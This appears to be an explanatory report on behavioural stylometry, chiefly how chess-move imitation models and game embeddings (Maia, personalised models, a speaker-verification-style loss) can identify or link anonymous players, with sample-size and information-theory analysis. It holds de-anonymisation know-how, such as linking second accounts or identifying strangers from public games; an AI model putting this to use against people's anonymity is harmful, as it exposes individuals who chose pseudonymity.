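# Identifying people from their behavioural style with models that imitate them

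## What does it mean to identify someone by how they act?

Behavioural stylometry means identifying a person from their decisions or actions alone. It grew out of stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, and applies the same idea to any behaviour a computer can record, such as game moves, code, keystrokes or gestures. A record of this kind is called a behavioural trace.

Suppose a strong chess player has an account under her own name on Lichess, a free chess website, and opens a second one under an invented name to try out new ideas before a tournament. Software compares the moves in a hundred games from the new account with games by several thousand known players, and returns her name. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, built a program that does nearly this. It picked the right player out of 2,844 in 86% of cases, without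 seeing the first moves of any game. They tested it by splitting the games of single accounts at random, which is probably easier than identifying the player behind a real second account, but they warned that keen players often have several accounts, which the method could link.

Some chess players want anonymous accounts. Lichess lets players with official chess titles compete anonymously, even in tournaments reserved for them. The site verifies their identities but does not publish them. *How to reveal the identity of an anonymous master*, a player's account of his own detective work, explains the motive: online games can seriously hurt a player's results in over-the-board tournaments. Many professionals therefore play different openings online from the ones they use in serious games. This is a form of obfuscation, which means changing one's behaviour, or the record of it, to make oneself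 harder to identify. The writer still identified one of his anonymous tournament opponents.

### Models that imitate people

An imitation model is trained to predict what a human would do next in a given situation. The usual way to build one is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning. The training data are pairs of a situation and the action a person took in it, such as a chess position and the move played. The model assigns a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actions people actually took more probable, on average across all the pairs. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) cites a self-driving vehicle from 1988 as an early use of the technique.

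In robotics, the demonstrator is normally an expert, and the textbook account of behavioural cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally. Models of ordinary chess players are built without that assumption, because a model of a weak player has to predict her mistakes as well as her good moves.

A population model imitates people in general, or people at one level of skill. The best-known example in chess is Maia, a family of nine models, each trained on games by players of roughly equal strength. A personalised model imitates one named person. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes 400 such models, each made by training Maia further on one player's games. A personalised model can also help identify the person it imitates. If a model trained on Anna's games predicts Anna's moves better than it predicts anyone else's, how accurately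 it predicts the moves in a set of unsigned games is evidence about whether Anna played them.

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "mimetic model" for a model that can act as a specific person would in situations that person never faced. It distinguishes four roles, which can all be filled by different people: the target whom the model imitates, the creator who builds it, the operator who runs it and the interactor who deals with it. The creator needs data about the target, directly or indirectly, but the technique doesn't require the target's agreement.

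Training a whole model for each person takes a lot of computation, so other methods use more compact descriptions. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents behaviour, with similar behaviour given similar numbers. The 2021 chess program computes a 512-number embedding for each game and averages these embeddings across a player's games to describe the player. It can compare players but cannot choose a move. A style vector is a short list of learned numbers that makes one shared model act like a particular person. The chess model of Omi and colleagues uses style vectors of 256 numbers and can both choose moves and recognise players.

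### Four tasks

People often use "identification" loosely for several different tasks.

| Task | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which of these people was it? | A chess fan has 100 unsigned games and a list of 2,000 players, and wants a name. |
| Verification | Was it this person? | A teacher asks whether a student wrote the program he handed in. |
| Linkage | Are these two accounts one person? | An investigator asks whether advertisements on two websites come from the same unknown seller. |
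| Attribute inference | What sort of person was it? | A company guesses a blogger's age from her prose. |

In research on text and code, identification is usually called attribution, and attribute inference is called profiling. Most of the work is on attribution. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026), a survey of research on recognising programmers, found few studies of verification alone. It suggests that attribution is more convenient to study because labelled datasets exist and accuracy is easy to compute. Courts and universities, however, mostly have a named suspect and need to know whether that person is the author. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) points out that ruling out the claimed author does not require finding the real one.

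*Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) gives an exact formulation of verification in chess by treating a player as a probability distribution over whole games, with each game a draw from it. The test is whether a new block of games could plausibly come from the same distribution as an older block. This is a useful definition of style because it covers more than averages. Two players can have the same average accuracy even if one plays worse in difficult positions and the other plays better. Turk and Polson ran their experiments on simulated players, so their work is more useful for defining style than for estimating how often real players can be told apart.

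Linking material to the same person doesn't require knowing their name. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) deals with escort advertisements that may involve human trafficking. Sellers often change their wording and pictures to avoid detection, and new sellers keep appearing. Software that groups the advertisements by author gives the investigator a set of advertisements from one unknown seller. If the seller then accidentally reveals their identity under any alias, that exposes all of the aliases. The same applies to a chess player with two accounts or a whistleblower with two pseudonyms.

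The tasks overlap in practice. *AIDBench* (2024) tests whether a language model can pick out, from a set of texts without author names, those written by the author of a query text. This is verification when there is only one candidate text and closer to linkage when there are many, and it becomes identification if somebody adds the authors' names.

Attribute inference is somewhat different because it predicts a category rather than a specific person. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) gives age and gender as examples. McIlroy-Young and colleagues thought their embeddings might reveal private characteristics of chess players, but they could not check because the public data do not include gender or nationality.

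### Closed worlds, open worlds and how to score them

An identification experiment tries to match a sample of behaviour, called the query set, to the person who produced it. The search covers a group of people called the candidate pool, and each candidate has a reference set of behaviour already known to be theirs. In the 2021 chess study, every query set and every reference set held 100 games, and no game appeared in both kinds of set.

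In that study, the player was always in the pool. This closed-world setting suits a simple measure called top-1 accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the first guess is the right person. The figure means little without the size of the pool, because a random guess has a 1 in 400 chance of being right with 400 candidates and a 1 in 2,844 chance with the larger pool. It can also mislead in other ways. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* lists a closed candidate set, tasks that recur in both training and test data, and templates that authors reuse among the possible causes of high accuracy.

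In the open-world setting the author may be anyone, so a good method must be able to return "none of these". People find this hard as well. In 2001 the English grandmaster Nigel Short announced in the *Telegraph* that he had played nearly 50 speed games on the Internet Chess Club against an anonymous opponent whom he took to be Bobby Fischer, the reclusive former world champion. Short was "99 per cent sure". ChessBase, a chess software and news company, retold the story in *The third coming of Bobby Fischer?*. According to passages that AdminX copied into a forum post of the same title, ChessBase thought a computer program was the obvious explanation. It invited readers to test this by forcing a program to begin with the stranger's odd first moves and then playing on against it. If ChessBase was right, Short had picked the best match from a set of candidates that did not include his real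 opponent.

Software can guard against this with a threshold. McIlroy-Young and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the software should rule out all the modelled players if none of their personalised models predicts the games well enough.

When a program may decline to answer, precision and recall describe its performance better than top-1 accuracy. Precision is the share of named matches that are right, and recall is the share of all true matches that the program finds. Suppose there are 1,000 unsigned accounts and 200 of them belong to people in the candidate pool. A cautious program names an owner for 100 accounts and is right about 90, so its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. With a lower confidence threshold, it names owners for 300 accounts and is right about 150. Recall rises to 75%, but precision drops to 50%, and the program attributes 150 accounts to the wrong person. The better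 threshold depends on what happens to the people named.

*AuthBench* (2026) describes how recent work on text increasingly treats attribution as a search through a large pool of candidates. Researchers often report Recall@K, which counts a success when a correct match appears among the first K results. A high Recall@K is useful to an investigator who will check a shortlist by hand, but it is a much weaker result than ranking a correct match first.

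### What an attacker needs

In computer security, an attacker is anyone who tries to get past a protection, which here is somebody's anonymity. To identify who produced an anonymous trace of behaviour, an attacker needs the trace itself, other behaviour labelled with the names of the people who produced it, and a model that can compare the two.

In chess, all three are easy to get. Lichess publishes its games, each tied to a username, and Omi and colleagues count more than six billion of them. The code for the 400 personalised models is public. The amount of labelled behaviour needed depends on the method. Personalised models need thousands of games from every candidate, while the embedding program works with 100 and almost as well with 50.

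In other settings, labelled behaviour is usually the hardest thing to get. If someone has never published code under her own name, a model can link her pseudonyms to one another but cannot find her name from the code alone. It also helps if the labelled and unlabelled behaviour are of the same kind, since a hundred chess games are a poor guide to how a person writes email. Companies that run platforms have an advantage because they hold both labelled and unlabelled behaviour from their users.

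### From the Federalist Papers to chess moves

The Polish philosopher Wincenty Lutosławski set out the basics of stylometry in 1890 to work out the order in which Plato wrote his dialogues. Later researchers took as their model a 1963 study of the *Federalist* papers, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay had published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win New York's support for the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison's authorship of twelve of the essays remained in dispute, and *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) tried to settle it by counting words. Sentence length didn't distinguish the two men, whose averages were 34.55 and 34.59 words. Words such as "war" didn't help either, because their frequency depends on the topic. The frequency of small filler words, which linguists call function words, varies little with the subject. The most useful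 was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

Hamilton would be expected to use "upon" six times in a 2,000-word essay, and Madison once in three essays of that length. If the counts follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, the chance of finding no "upon" in one such essay is about 0.25% for Hamilton and 72% for Madison, so its absence favours Madison by nearly 290 to 1. Writers vary more between pieces than the Poisson distribution allows, and Mosteller and Wallace also used a distribution that accounts for this and gives less extreme odds. Most words are much weaker evidence than "upon", and their main method used Bayes' theorem to combine the evidence from many words. In a companion analysis, they used about half of the papers of known authorship to choose and weight words, then tested the result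 on the rest. They concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed papers.

Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, credits the study with two practices that the field has kept: examining frequent features and combining many individually weak clues. The study considered only two candidates. *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers* argues that both men contributed to the disputed essays. If so, naming either one as the sole author cannot be fully correct.

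Researchers later applied the approach to signatures, voices and source code. Decisions were a less obvious target. Function words identify writers largely because writers hardly notice them, whereas chess players think about their moves, and players of equal strength often see the same good one. McIlroy-Young and colleagues expected models of individuals to do little better than models of the population, and were wrong. Players of the board game Go can also be identified by their moves. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports picking the right player out of 200 in 97% of cases from the first ten moves of 100 games, but in only 11.5% with five games.

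The chess research uses a few terms of its own. A ply is one move by one player, so White's move and Black's reply make two. A rating measures a player's strength from past results; on Lichess, someone rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. A blunder, in the 2022 study of personalised models, is a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 10%. The opening is the first phase of the game, which many players study in advance and repeat from memory. By ply 20, fewer than one in ten positions in a player's test games also occurred in the games used for training. Players are very easy to identify from their openings, but openings mostly reveal what someone has memorised, so researchers often remove them before testing whether a model can recognise how a person decides.

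## How can a model trained to predict moves tell players apart?

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained 400 chess models, each to predict the moves of one player. The models were never trained to recognise anyone, but when all 400 predict the moves in an unnamed player's games, the one that gets the most moves right is usually that player's own. The study circulated from 2020 and appeared in 2022. Later methods are more accurate, but this one shows most clearly why a model that imitates people well can also identify them, and the same reasoning applies to behaviour other than chess.

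### From players in general to one player

The work starts from Maia, the family of population models that McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Maia uses the neural network design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and looks for the move most likely to win, whereas Maia learns from games between people on Lichess and predicts the move a person would most likely play. Its nine versions cover ratings from 1100 to 1900 in steps of 100, and each learned from 12 million games.

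Strong chess programs search through many possible continuations before choosing a move. Maia does not, because searching made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Giving the network each player's last six moves in addition to the current position improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the person played. The researchers left out the first ten plies of each game and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Maia's hit rates ranged from 46% to 53%. Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, scored 33% to 41%, and the best version of Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, reached 46%. Each Maia model did best on players rated close to those in its training data. Population models have improved since then. *Amadeus*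 (Hanna, 2026) cites a hit rate of 57.1% for Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) describes as the most accurate predictor of human moves. No model can get near 100%, because the same player will not always choose the same move in the same position.

A Maia model makes the same prediction for any two players with the same rating. To model individual players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose 400 Lichess players who had each played at least 20,000 games and had average ratings between 1000 and 2000. They fine-tuned a copy of Maia for each player, continuing its training on 80% of that player's games, and kept the rest for adjusting and testing the models. Training one model took about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor.

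Every personalised model started from the Maia model for 1900-rated players, even if the player was much weaker, because the choice of Maia model hardly affected the result. Starting from random numbers instead made the predictions considerably worse, so much of a personalised model's ability to predict one person comes from other people's games.

On average, the personalised models had hit rates 4 to 5 percentage points above those of the best-fitting Maia model. The gain depended heavily on how many games a player had played. For players with about 40,000 games, the hit rate rose from 52.8% to 58.0%, and for those with 5,000 it rose from 53.2% to 55.0%. For players with 1,000 games it fell from 52.7% to 49.7%, probably because the models learned accidental features of a small sample.

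Memorised openings cannot explain the whole gain. By ply 30, only 0.02% of positions had also occurred in the training games, and the personalised models still predicted moves better than Maia. This was true for both good moves and blunders. The models also did well on games from December 2020, which came after all the training games.

Later studies found similar gains in other settings. Omi and colleagues used one shared model with a style vector for each of 47,864 players, and raised the average hit rate from 54.4% to 59.0%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less data. The method first trains a model on players with long records, called prototypes. For a new player, it finds the most similar prototypes, uses a weighted average of their embeddings as the player's starting embedding, and adjusts only that embedding. With about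 20 games per player, the hit rate rose from 51.5% to 53.2%.

This matters for privacy because most people do not leave long records. Tang and colleagues estimate that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. A person can play twenty games of fast chess in an evening or two.

### Whose model predicts the games best?

To identify a player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 models on a set of that player's test games and chose the person whose model correctly predicted the largest share of moves. They repeated this with fewer games and with the early moves removed.

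| Unsigned games | All moves | From ply 10 on | From ply 30 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

The 98% is less impressive because players can be identified without a personalised model if their opening moves are available. In their 2021 study, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested a simple program on the same 400 players. It recorded only the first five moves a player made in each game, and with 100 games it named the right person 99% of the time.

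The accuracy figures that exclude early moves are more informative. Even the lowest, 11%, is 44 times better than chance. Accuracy also falls because starting at ply 30 removes about 15 of the player's moves from every game, leaving less evidence.

The personalised models identified 55% of the players from their later moves, but the embedding program from the 2021 study identified 95% of the same players from move 15 onwards. A simple count of the moves they played at moves 16 to 20, which ignored the position on the board, identified 48%. The personalised models did only slightly better than this count, so choosing the model with the most hits must waste a lot of information.

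McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried to identify players from their blunders alone, which made up roughly 35% of all moves. Accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. The researchers concluded that mistakes are the most revealing moves, but a gain of two or three players out of 400 is weak evidence for that. It is more remarkable that about a third of the moves were enough. Players seem to be identifiable by which mistakes they make, because a program that looked only at how much each move worsened the player's position was right in at most 1.4% of cases.

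### Why a small edge is enough

An edge of 5 percentage points is hard to detect in one game. If a player makes 30 moves that count, the right model will on average predict only one or two more of them correctly than a wrong one, and luck will often reverse that lead. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the typical effect of luck grows only with its square root. With four times as many moves, the lead quadruples but the effect of luck only doubles.

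McIlroy-Young and colleagues turned this into a bound on how many moves are sufficient. Suppose every model has a hit rate of p, at least 50%, on other people's moves and a slightly higher hit rate of p(1 + ε) on its own player's moves. There are n candidates and m unsigned moves, and δ is the acceptable risk of a wrong answer. The right model will then have the most hits with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

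m > (24/ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ)).

The proof sets a threshold halfway between the two expected scores, at pm(1 + ε/2) hits. The right model should score above it and all the others below. Chernoff bounds limit the probability that a sum of independent random events strays far from its average. Under these bounds, the probability that any one wrong model scores above the threshold is less than e^(−ε²m/24). The same limit applies to the probability that the right model scores below it, at least for ε up to 0.5. Adding these probabilities over all n models gives a total risk of less than n × e^(−ε²m/24), and setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

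Halving the edge quadruples the number of moves needed. The size of the candidate pool matters much less because the number of moves grows with the logarithm of that size. With ε = 0.1, making the pool ten times larger adds about 5,500 moves, whether it grows from 400 people to 4,000 or from 40,000 to 400,000.

With 400 candidates, hit rates of 50% and 55% (so ε = 0.1) and a 10% risk of error, the formula gives about 19,900 moves. The paper's calculation has ln(100) where it should have ln(10). Using ln(100) would give about 25,400 moves, not the "< 20000" given in the paper.

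At 30 moves a game, 19,900 moves is more than 660 games, but the experiment reached 95% with 100 games. The two results are consistent because the bound gives a number of moves that is guaranteed to be enough under its assumptions, and fewer can be enough in practice.

A normal approximation, which is this report's calculation and not the paper's, gives a more realistic estimate. One hundred games contain about 3,000 moves by the player, of which the right model should predict 1,650 correctly and a wrong one 1,500. Each total has a standard deviation of about 27. If the two vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 39, so the expected gap of 150 is about 3.9 standard deviations. A given wrong model would therefore score higher than the right one about once in 20,000 comparisons. With 399 wrong models in the comparison, the right model would still score highest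 about 99% of the time.

The same assumptions predict success in about 51% of cases with 30 games and 12% with 10. The actual figures from ply 10 on were 95% with 100 games, 81% with 30 and 47% with 10. The approximation slightly overestimates success with 100 games and greatly underestimates it with 30 or 10. This is probably partly because an unusual player can stand out in ten games, while a very ordinary one may still be hard to identify after a hundred.

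The estimate is also too pessimistic because it assumes that the models' hits are independent. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues compared five of the Maia models and found that any two predicted the same move in 65% to 79% of positions. The personalised models all started from one Maia model, so they probably agree on most moves as well. When two models predict the same move, they are both right or both wrong, so only the moves on which they disagree can change the difference between their numbers of hits. If they agree on 75% of moves, the standard deviation of that difference falls from 39 to at most 27, and the same lead of 150 hits is worth at least 5.5 standard deviations.

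The bound holds even if the models' scores are correlated, but it is no tighter when they are. If the unsigned games happen to be unusually predictable, all the models score well and their order need not change. The bound still includes this case in the risk of error because the proof compares each model's score with a fixed threshold.

Both calculations also treat successive moves as independent, which errs in the other direction. A player who reaches a familiar type of position may be easy to predict for the next ten moves, so 3,000 real moves provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones.

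### Using all of the model's probabilities

A hit count uses only the model's first choice. Suppose Anna plays a move that had a probability of 30% under her own model and 5% under Ben's, and that neither model ranked first. Neither model scores a hit, although the move was six times as probable under Anna's model. A better method is to add up, for each model, the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the moves played. This total is the model's log-likelihood, and the difference between two models' totals measures how strongly the moves favour one player over the other. Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from different words in the *Federalist* papers in much the same way.

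Hanna applied this test to eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Each player's model combined one general model of elite play with 128 numbers learned from that player's games against people outside the group. For all eight, the player's own model gave their other games a higher likelihood than any of the other seven players' models did.

The personalised model's average gain over the general model was only about 0.007 nats per move. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and a gain of 0.007 nats means the personalised model made the player's moves about 0.7% more probable. But these gains multiply, so over 1,000 moves the personalised model makes the player's whole sequence of moves about 900 times more probable than the general model does.

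Hit rates are hard to raise for strong players. The 2022 study did not achieve its usual gains for grandmasters. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fine-tuned a population model for 16 leading players of the twentieth century and raised the average hit rate only from 45.0% to 45.5%. The rate fell slightly for Capablanca, Korchnoi and Larsen.

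The players were nevertheless easy to tell apart by another measure. Sogliuzzo and colleagues compared the overall distribution of each player's moves in two separate sets of games, using a scale on which 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Two sets by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while sets by different players differed by at least 0.101. Some of the difference between players may reflect changing fashions, since their careers were decades apart. Still, a small improvement in hit rate from personalisation does not show that the players are anonymous.

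The likelihood test also works for text. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) describes a method that trains one language model per author and attributes an unsigned document to the author whose model predicts it best. Before comparing the models, it corrects each one's score by its performance on a common collection of texts. Without that correction, a model that predicted everyone's writing well could be chosen even if its author hadn't written the document. The 2022 chess study compared raw hit rates, so a model that predicted chess players well in general had an unfair advantage.

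### Why useful personalisation makes people identifiable

Information theory explains why prediction and identification go together. Consider one situation, such as a particular chess position. Let p(a) be the probability that a person drawn from the group takes action a, and p(a|i) the probability that person i does. Bayes' theorem gives

p(a|i) / p(a) = p(i|a) / p(i).

The left side measures how much knowing who is acting helps to predict the action. The right side measures how much seeing the action raises the probability that person i took it. Suppose Anna plays a certain knight move twice as often as the group does. A perfect personalised model of Anna would give the move twice the probability that a perfect population model would. Anyone who sees the move in an anonymous game should therefore consider Anna twice as likely to be the player as before.

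Taking the logarithm of this ratio and averaging it over all people and actions gives the mutual information between identity and action:

I = Σ p(i,a) × ln[ p(i,a) / (p(i) p(a)) ].

*On the Relation Between Identifiability, Differential Privacy and Mutual-Information Privacy* (2014) uses mutual information to measure how much a published database reveals, on average, about the private one behind it. Applied to people's actions, mutual information is both the average gain in log-likelihood from knowing who is acting and the average amount that an action reveals about who acted. So if personalisation makes a perfect model better at predicting people, their actions must carry some information about their identities. Privacy limits on training create the same trade-off between privacy and prediction, because a model cannot use individual differences that it was prevented from learning.

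If there are no individual differences, both quantities are zero. *Sometimes You Want to Go Where Everybody Knows your Name* (2018) makes the related practical point that there is little room for personalisation where users always behave the same.

The information needed to identify someone depends on the number of candidates. *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (2023) uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to show that accuracy among n equally likely people cannot exceed (1 + I)/log n, where I is the information that all the observations together give about identity. With base-2 logarithms, which measure information in bits, identifying 95% of 400 players requires at least 7.2 bits. Spread over 3,000 moves, that is 0.0024 bits per move, or about 0.0017 nats. The average gain for Hanna's grandmasters was four times as large. A product could therefore collect enough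 behaviour to identify most of its users even if personalisation improved it so little that they would hardly notice.

The two quantities are exactly equal only for perfect models. In practice, a personalised model may beat a population model partly because the population model was badly trained, and that part of the gain carries no information about the individual. Mutual information is also an average, so it can be low for a group in which most people behave alike and a few are unmistakable.

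### What if people differ only in skill, or only in the situations they reach?

The argument shows that actions carry information about identity, but that information might only be how good a player is. A personalised model that learned nothing else would predict the player's moves better than a model of all players, but no better than a model of players at the same level, and the moves would not be enough to identify the player.

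The evidence from chess rules out skill as the only difference between players that these models detect. The gain of 4 to 5 percentage points was over the Maia model that best fitted each player's level. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also repeated their 2021 test within groups of players whose ratings differed by less than 100 points. Using moves from move 15 onwards, the embedding program identified 92.5% of the 522 players rated from 1900 to 1999 and 97.6% of the 297 rated from 1600 to 1699. If it had detected only skill, it would have scored close to chance, which is well below 1%. Skill does still affect the embeddings. When Tang and colleagues plotted the starting embeddings for new players, the points lay roughly along a line from weak to strong, with some scatter that they attribute to individual style.

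Alternatively, people might all act alike in the same situation but find themselves in different situations. Two drivers might handle every bend identically but live in different towns. Knowing who is driving would not help a model predict how the car takes a given bend, so personalisation would bring no gain. The record of each journey would still identify the driver, because it would show where the car went. By the chain rule of information theory, the information a whole trace carries about who produced it equals the information in the situations plus the information in the actions given those situations. Personalisation gains of the kind measured in chess reflect only the second part, so a gain implies that people are identifiable, but they may be identifiable even without one.

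A chess player's earlier moves help create the positions she reaches later, so removing the opening does not remove its effects. In the 2021 study, embeddings computed only from move 15 onwards still grouped games by White's first move. This also complicates the 2022 study's results. A model fine-tuned on Anna's games has trained on more of the types of position she likes, so it might predict anybody's moves in those positions better than Ben's model would. It could then be the best predictor of Anna's games even if she plays such positions exactly as others do.

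The cleanest way to separate the two explanations would be to compare the moves different people make in identical positions, but few positions recur after the opening. Omi and colleagues came close by running the models of five randomly chosen players on the same 131,072 positions. The models' moves differed measurably, for example in how much danger they created around the king and how well they used a pair of bishops. The players themselves did not make these moves, but differences in the positions cannot explain why the moves differed.

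## How does one model recognise tens of thousands of players?

Comparing personalised models becomes impractical when the candidate pool is large. At 40 minutes per model, one graphics processor would need about three years to train models of 41,184 players, and every model would then have to be run on each set of unsigned games. In 2021, McIlroy-Young and colleagues avoided these problems by training a single network that turns anyone's games into an embedding, so adding a candidate requires no further training.

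### From a move to a player

The network first turns each of the player's moves into 320 numbers, using layers of the same kind as Maia's. Its input is the board just before the move and the board just after it. Each board is a stack of 8-by-8 grids, one for each type and colour of piece, and a few more grids record details such as castling rights. The network doesn't encode the opponent's moves separately, but their effects are visible in the positions.

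A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then combines the moves of one game. It takes their order into account, and its representation of each move can depend on all the others. The network averages these representations and compresses the result to the 512 numbers that describe the game. Averaging these numbers over a player's games gives a description of the player.

To identify who played the games in a query set, the program averages the games' embeddings and picks the candidate whose reference average is most similar. It compares averages by cosine similarity, which treats each one as an arrow and depends only on the angle between them. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

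Averaging helps because a single game is a noisy sample of someone's style. Turk and Polson show, for their mathematical description of chess games, that the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of games. If each game's description has length at most R, replacing one of N games shifts the average by at most 2R/N, which makes large errors very unlikely when N is large. The embeddings from the 2021 network all have the same length, so the same argument applies to them if the games are roughly independent. Going from 25 games to 100 halves the typical error, but halving it again takes 400 games. This is consistent with accuracy levelling off at around 50 games.

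### A loss function from voice recognition

The network still has to learn which features of a move help identify the player. Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, so the choice of loss determines what it learns. McIlroy-Young and colleagues adapted a loss from speech research. Wan, Wang and colleagues at Google had introduced it in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (2017) to check whether a recording of a phrase such as "OK Google" came from a particular speaker. Compared with Google's previous method, it lowered the error rate by more than 10% and cut training time by 60%.

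Each training step in the chess study used 20 games from each of 40 players, with up to 32 consecutive moves from each game. Let y(j,i) be the embedding of game i by player j, and let c(k) be the average embedding of player k's games in that step. The score of the game against player k is

S(k) = w × cos(y(j,i), c(k)) + b,

where w and b are also learned. When k is the player who actually played the game, the average leaves that game out. The loss for the game is

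L = −S(j) + ln Σ exp(S(k)),

where the sum runs over all the players in the step. This is the same as giving each player a share proportional to exp(S(k)) and taking minus the logarithm of the right player's share. The loss is close to zero when the right player has nearly the whole share. The offset b raises every score equally and cancels out.

Suppose, for example, that an embedding has only two numbers and a fixed length, so that each game is a point on a circle and can be described by one angle. Anna has games at 10° and 40°, Ben at 60° and 80°, and Carla at 170° and 190°. Anna's game at 40° is 30° from her other game and also 30° from Ben's average, which is at 70°. Carla's average, at 180°, is much farther away. With w = 10, the loss is high because the game is as close to Ben as it is to Anna. If training moves the game to 25°, the loss almost disappears.

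| Position of Anna's game | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | Similarity to Carla | Anna's share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.77 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 25° | 0.97 | 0.71 | −0.91 | 93% | 0.07 |

The example also shows why a game has to be left out of its own player's average. Including the game at 40° would move Anna's average to 25° and lower that game's loss from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the game is no more similar to her other game.

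Training changes the network's parameters, so it cannot shift where the network places one game without shifting every game by every player. With thousands of players, this favours features that stay stable across a person's games and differ between people.

Now suppose Dana, who took no part in the training, joins the pool. Her reference games average 125° and her unsigned games average 118°. The program names her because no other player's reference average is as close to 118°. It can name someone who wasn't in the training because the network has no built-in list of names.

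### Recognising strangers

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this on Lichess blitz games, in which each player has three to seven minutes. They chose active players with steady ratings averaging between 1000 and 2000. They trained the network on 63.7 million games played by 16,181 of them and kept the rest for testing. The main candidate pool was the 2,844 players with at least 10,000 games.

Given only the moves from move 15 on, the program identified 86.0% of the 578 players who were not in its training data and 85.3% of the 2,266 who were. Given whole games, it identified 97.9% and 98.2%. Staying out of the training data therefore gave these players no protection. An attacker could train such a network on volunteers and then use it to identify anyone with a few dozen public games.

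Identifying strangers well requires training on many other people. When trained on only 400 players, the same kind of network identified 49.7% of the 578 strangers from move 15 on, and 79.1% from whole games.

*PlayerEmbed* (Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in DDraceNetwork, a free platform game in which players swing through obstacle courses with a grappling hook. Its network receives data 50 times a second on which keys and mouse buttons the player is pressing, where the cursor is and how fast the character is moving. The network turns each 20 seconds of play into an embedding of 128 numbers, and the program averages six embeddings before naming a player.

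When trained on 100 players, the model identified 99.98% of them but only 63.6% of players it had not trained on. When trained on 1,000, it identified 95.0% of them and 87.9% of new players. The improvement on new players is larger than it looks, because the model had to pick them out of 2,000 candidates instead of 1,100. A network trained on a few people can rely on whatever features happen to distinguish them, and these may be useless for identifying anyone else.

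Two minutes of play were enough for these results, though the candidates were all among the game's most active players. The model may also have identified players partly by their software. When Schneider and colleagues plotted the players' embeddings, four groups of 20 to 30 people were separate from the rest, and the members of each group used the same modification of the game. Two of the modifications appeared to be cheating programs.

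### Larger pools

Identification gets harder as the pool grows, but accuracy falls less than proportionally. Given games from move 15 on, the 2021 chess program found the right player in 85.4% of cases among 2,844 candidates, 73.7% among 9,465 and 54.0% among 41,184.

Players seem to vary widely in how distinctive they are, with some having a near-double in a pool of a few thousand and others having none among tens of thousands. If every wrong candidate had the same small, independent chance of resembling the unsigned games more than the right one does, the result for the smallest pool would imply an accuracy of about 59% among 9,465 candidates and 10% among 41,184. The actual figures are much higher.

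The larger pools also contained less active players, with as few as 1,000 games, so pool size may not explain the whole decline. In the smaller pool, however, activity made little difference. Accuracy among strangers was between 85% and 90% whether the evaluation covered everyone with at least 10,000 games or only those with more than 40,000.

Even 41,184 players are a small part of Lichess, which has about 11 million according to Tang and colleagues. The three results do not show how well the program would do with all of them, most of whom have played far fewer games. But an attacker seldom needs to search everyone, because the anonymous account's rating is also public and rules out most players.

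Accuracy depends more on the number of similar candidates than on the total number. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues searched for 408 top-ranked players among 2,157 such players, accuracy was 30.8%. Adding 2,844 amateurs to the pool lowered it only to 30.1%.

### What openings give away

Most of the difference between 86% and 98% comes from memorised openings. A simple count of each player's first five moves identified 93% of the 578 strangers among the 2,844 candidates, but the same count for moves 16 to 20 identified 24%.

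This effect still has some influence on the 86%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained another network only on moves from the 15th onwards and tested it on 232 players. It identified 39% of them, whereas the main network identified 99% in the same test. The main network was also trained on openings, and it probably learned to recognise the kinds of position they lead to. If so, it can partly infer from a middlegame position how the game began. The other network also had fewer moves from each game to learn from, which may partly explain its poor result.

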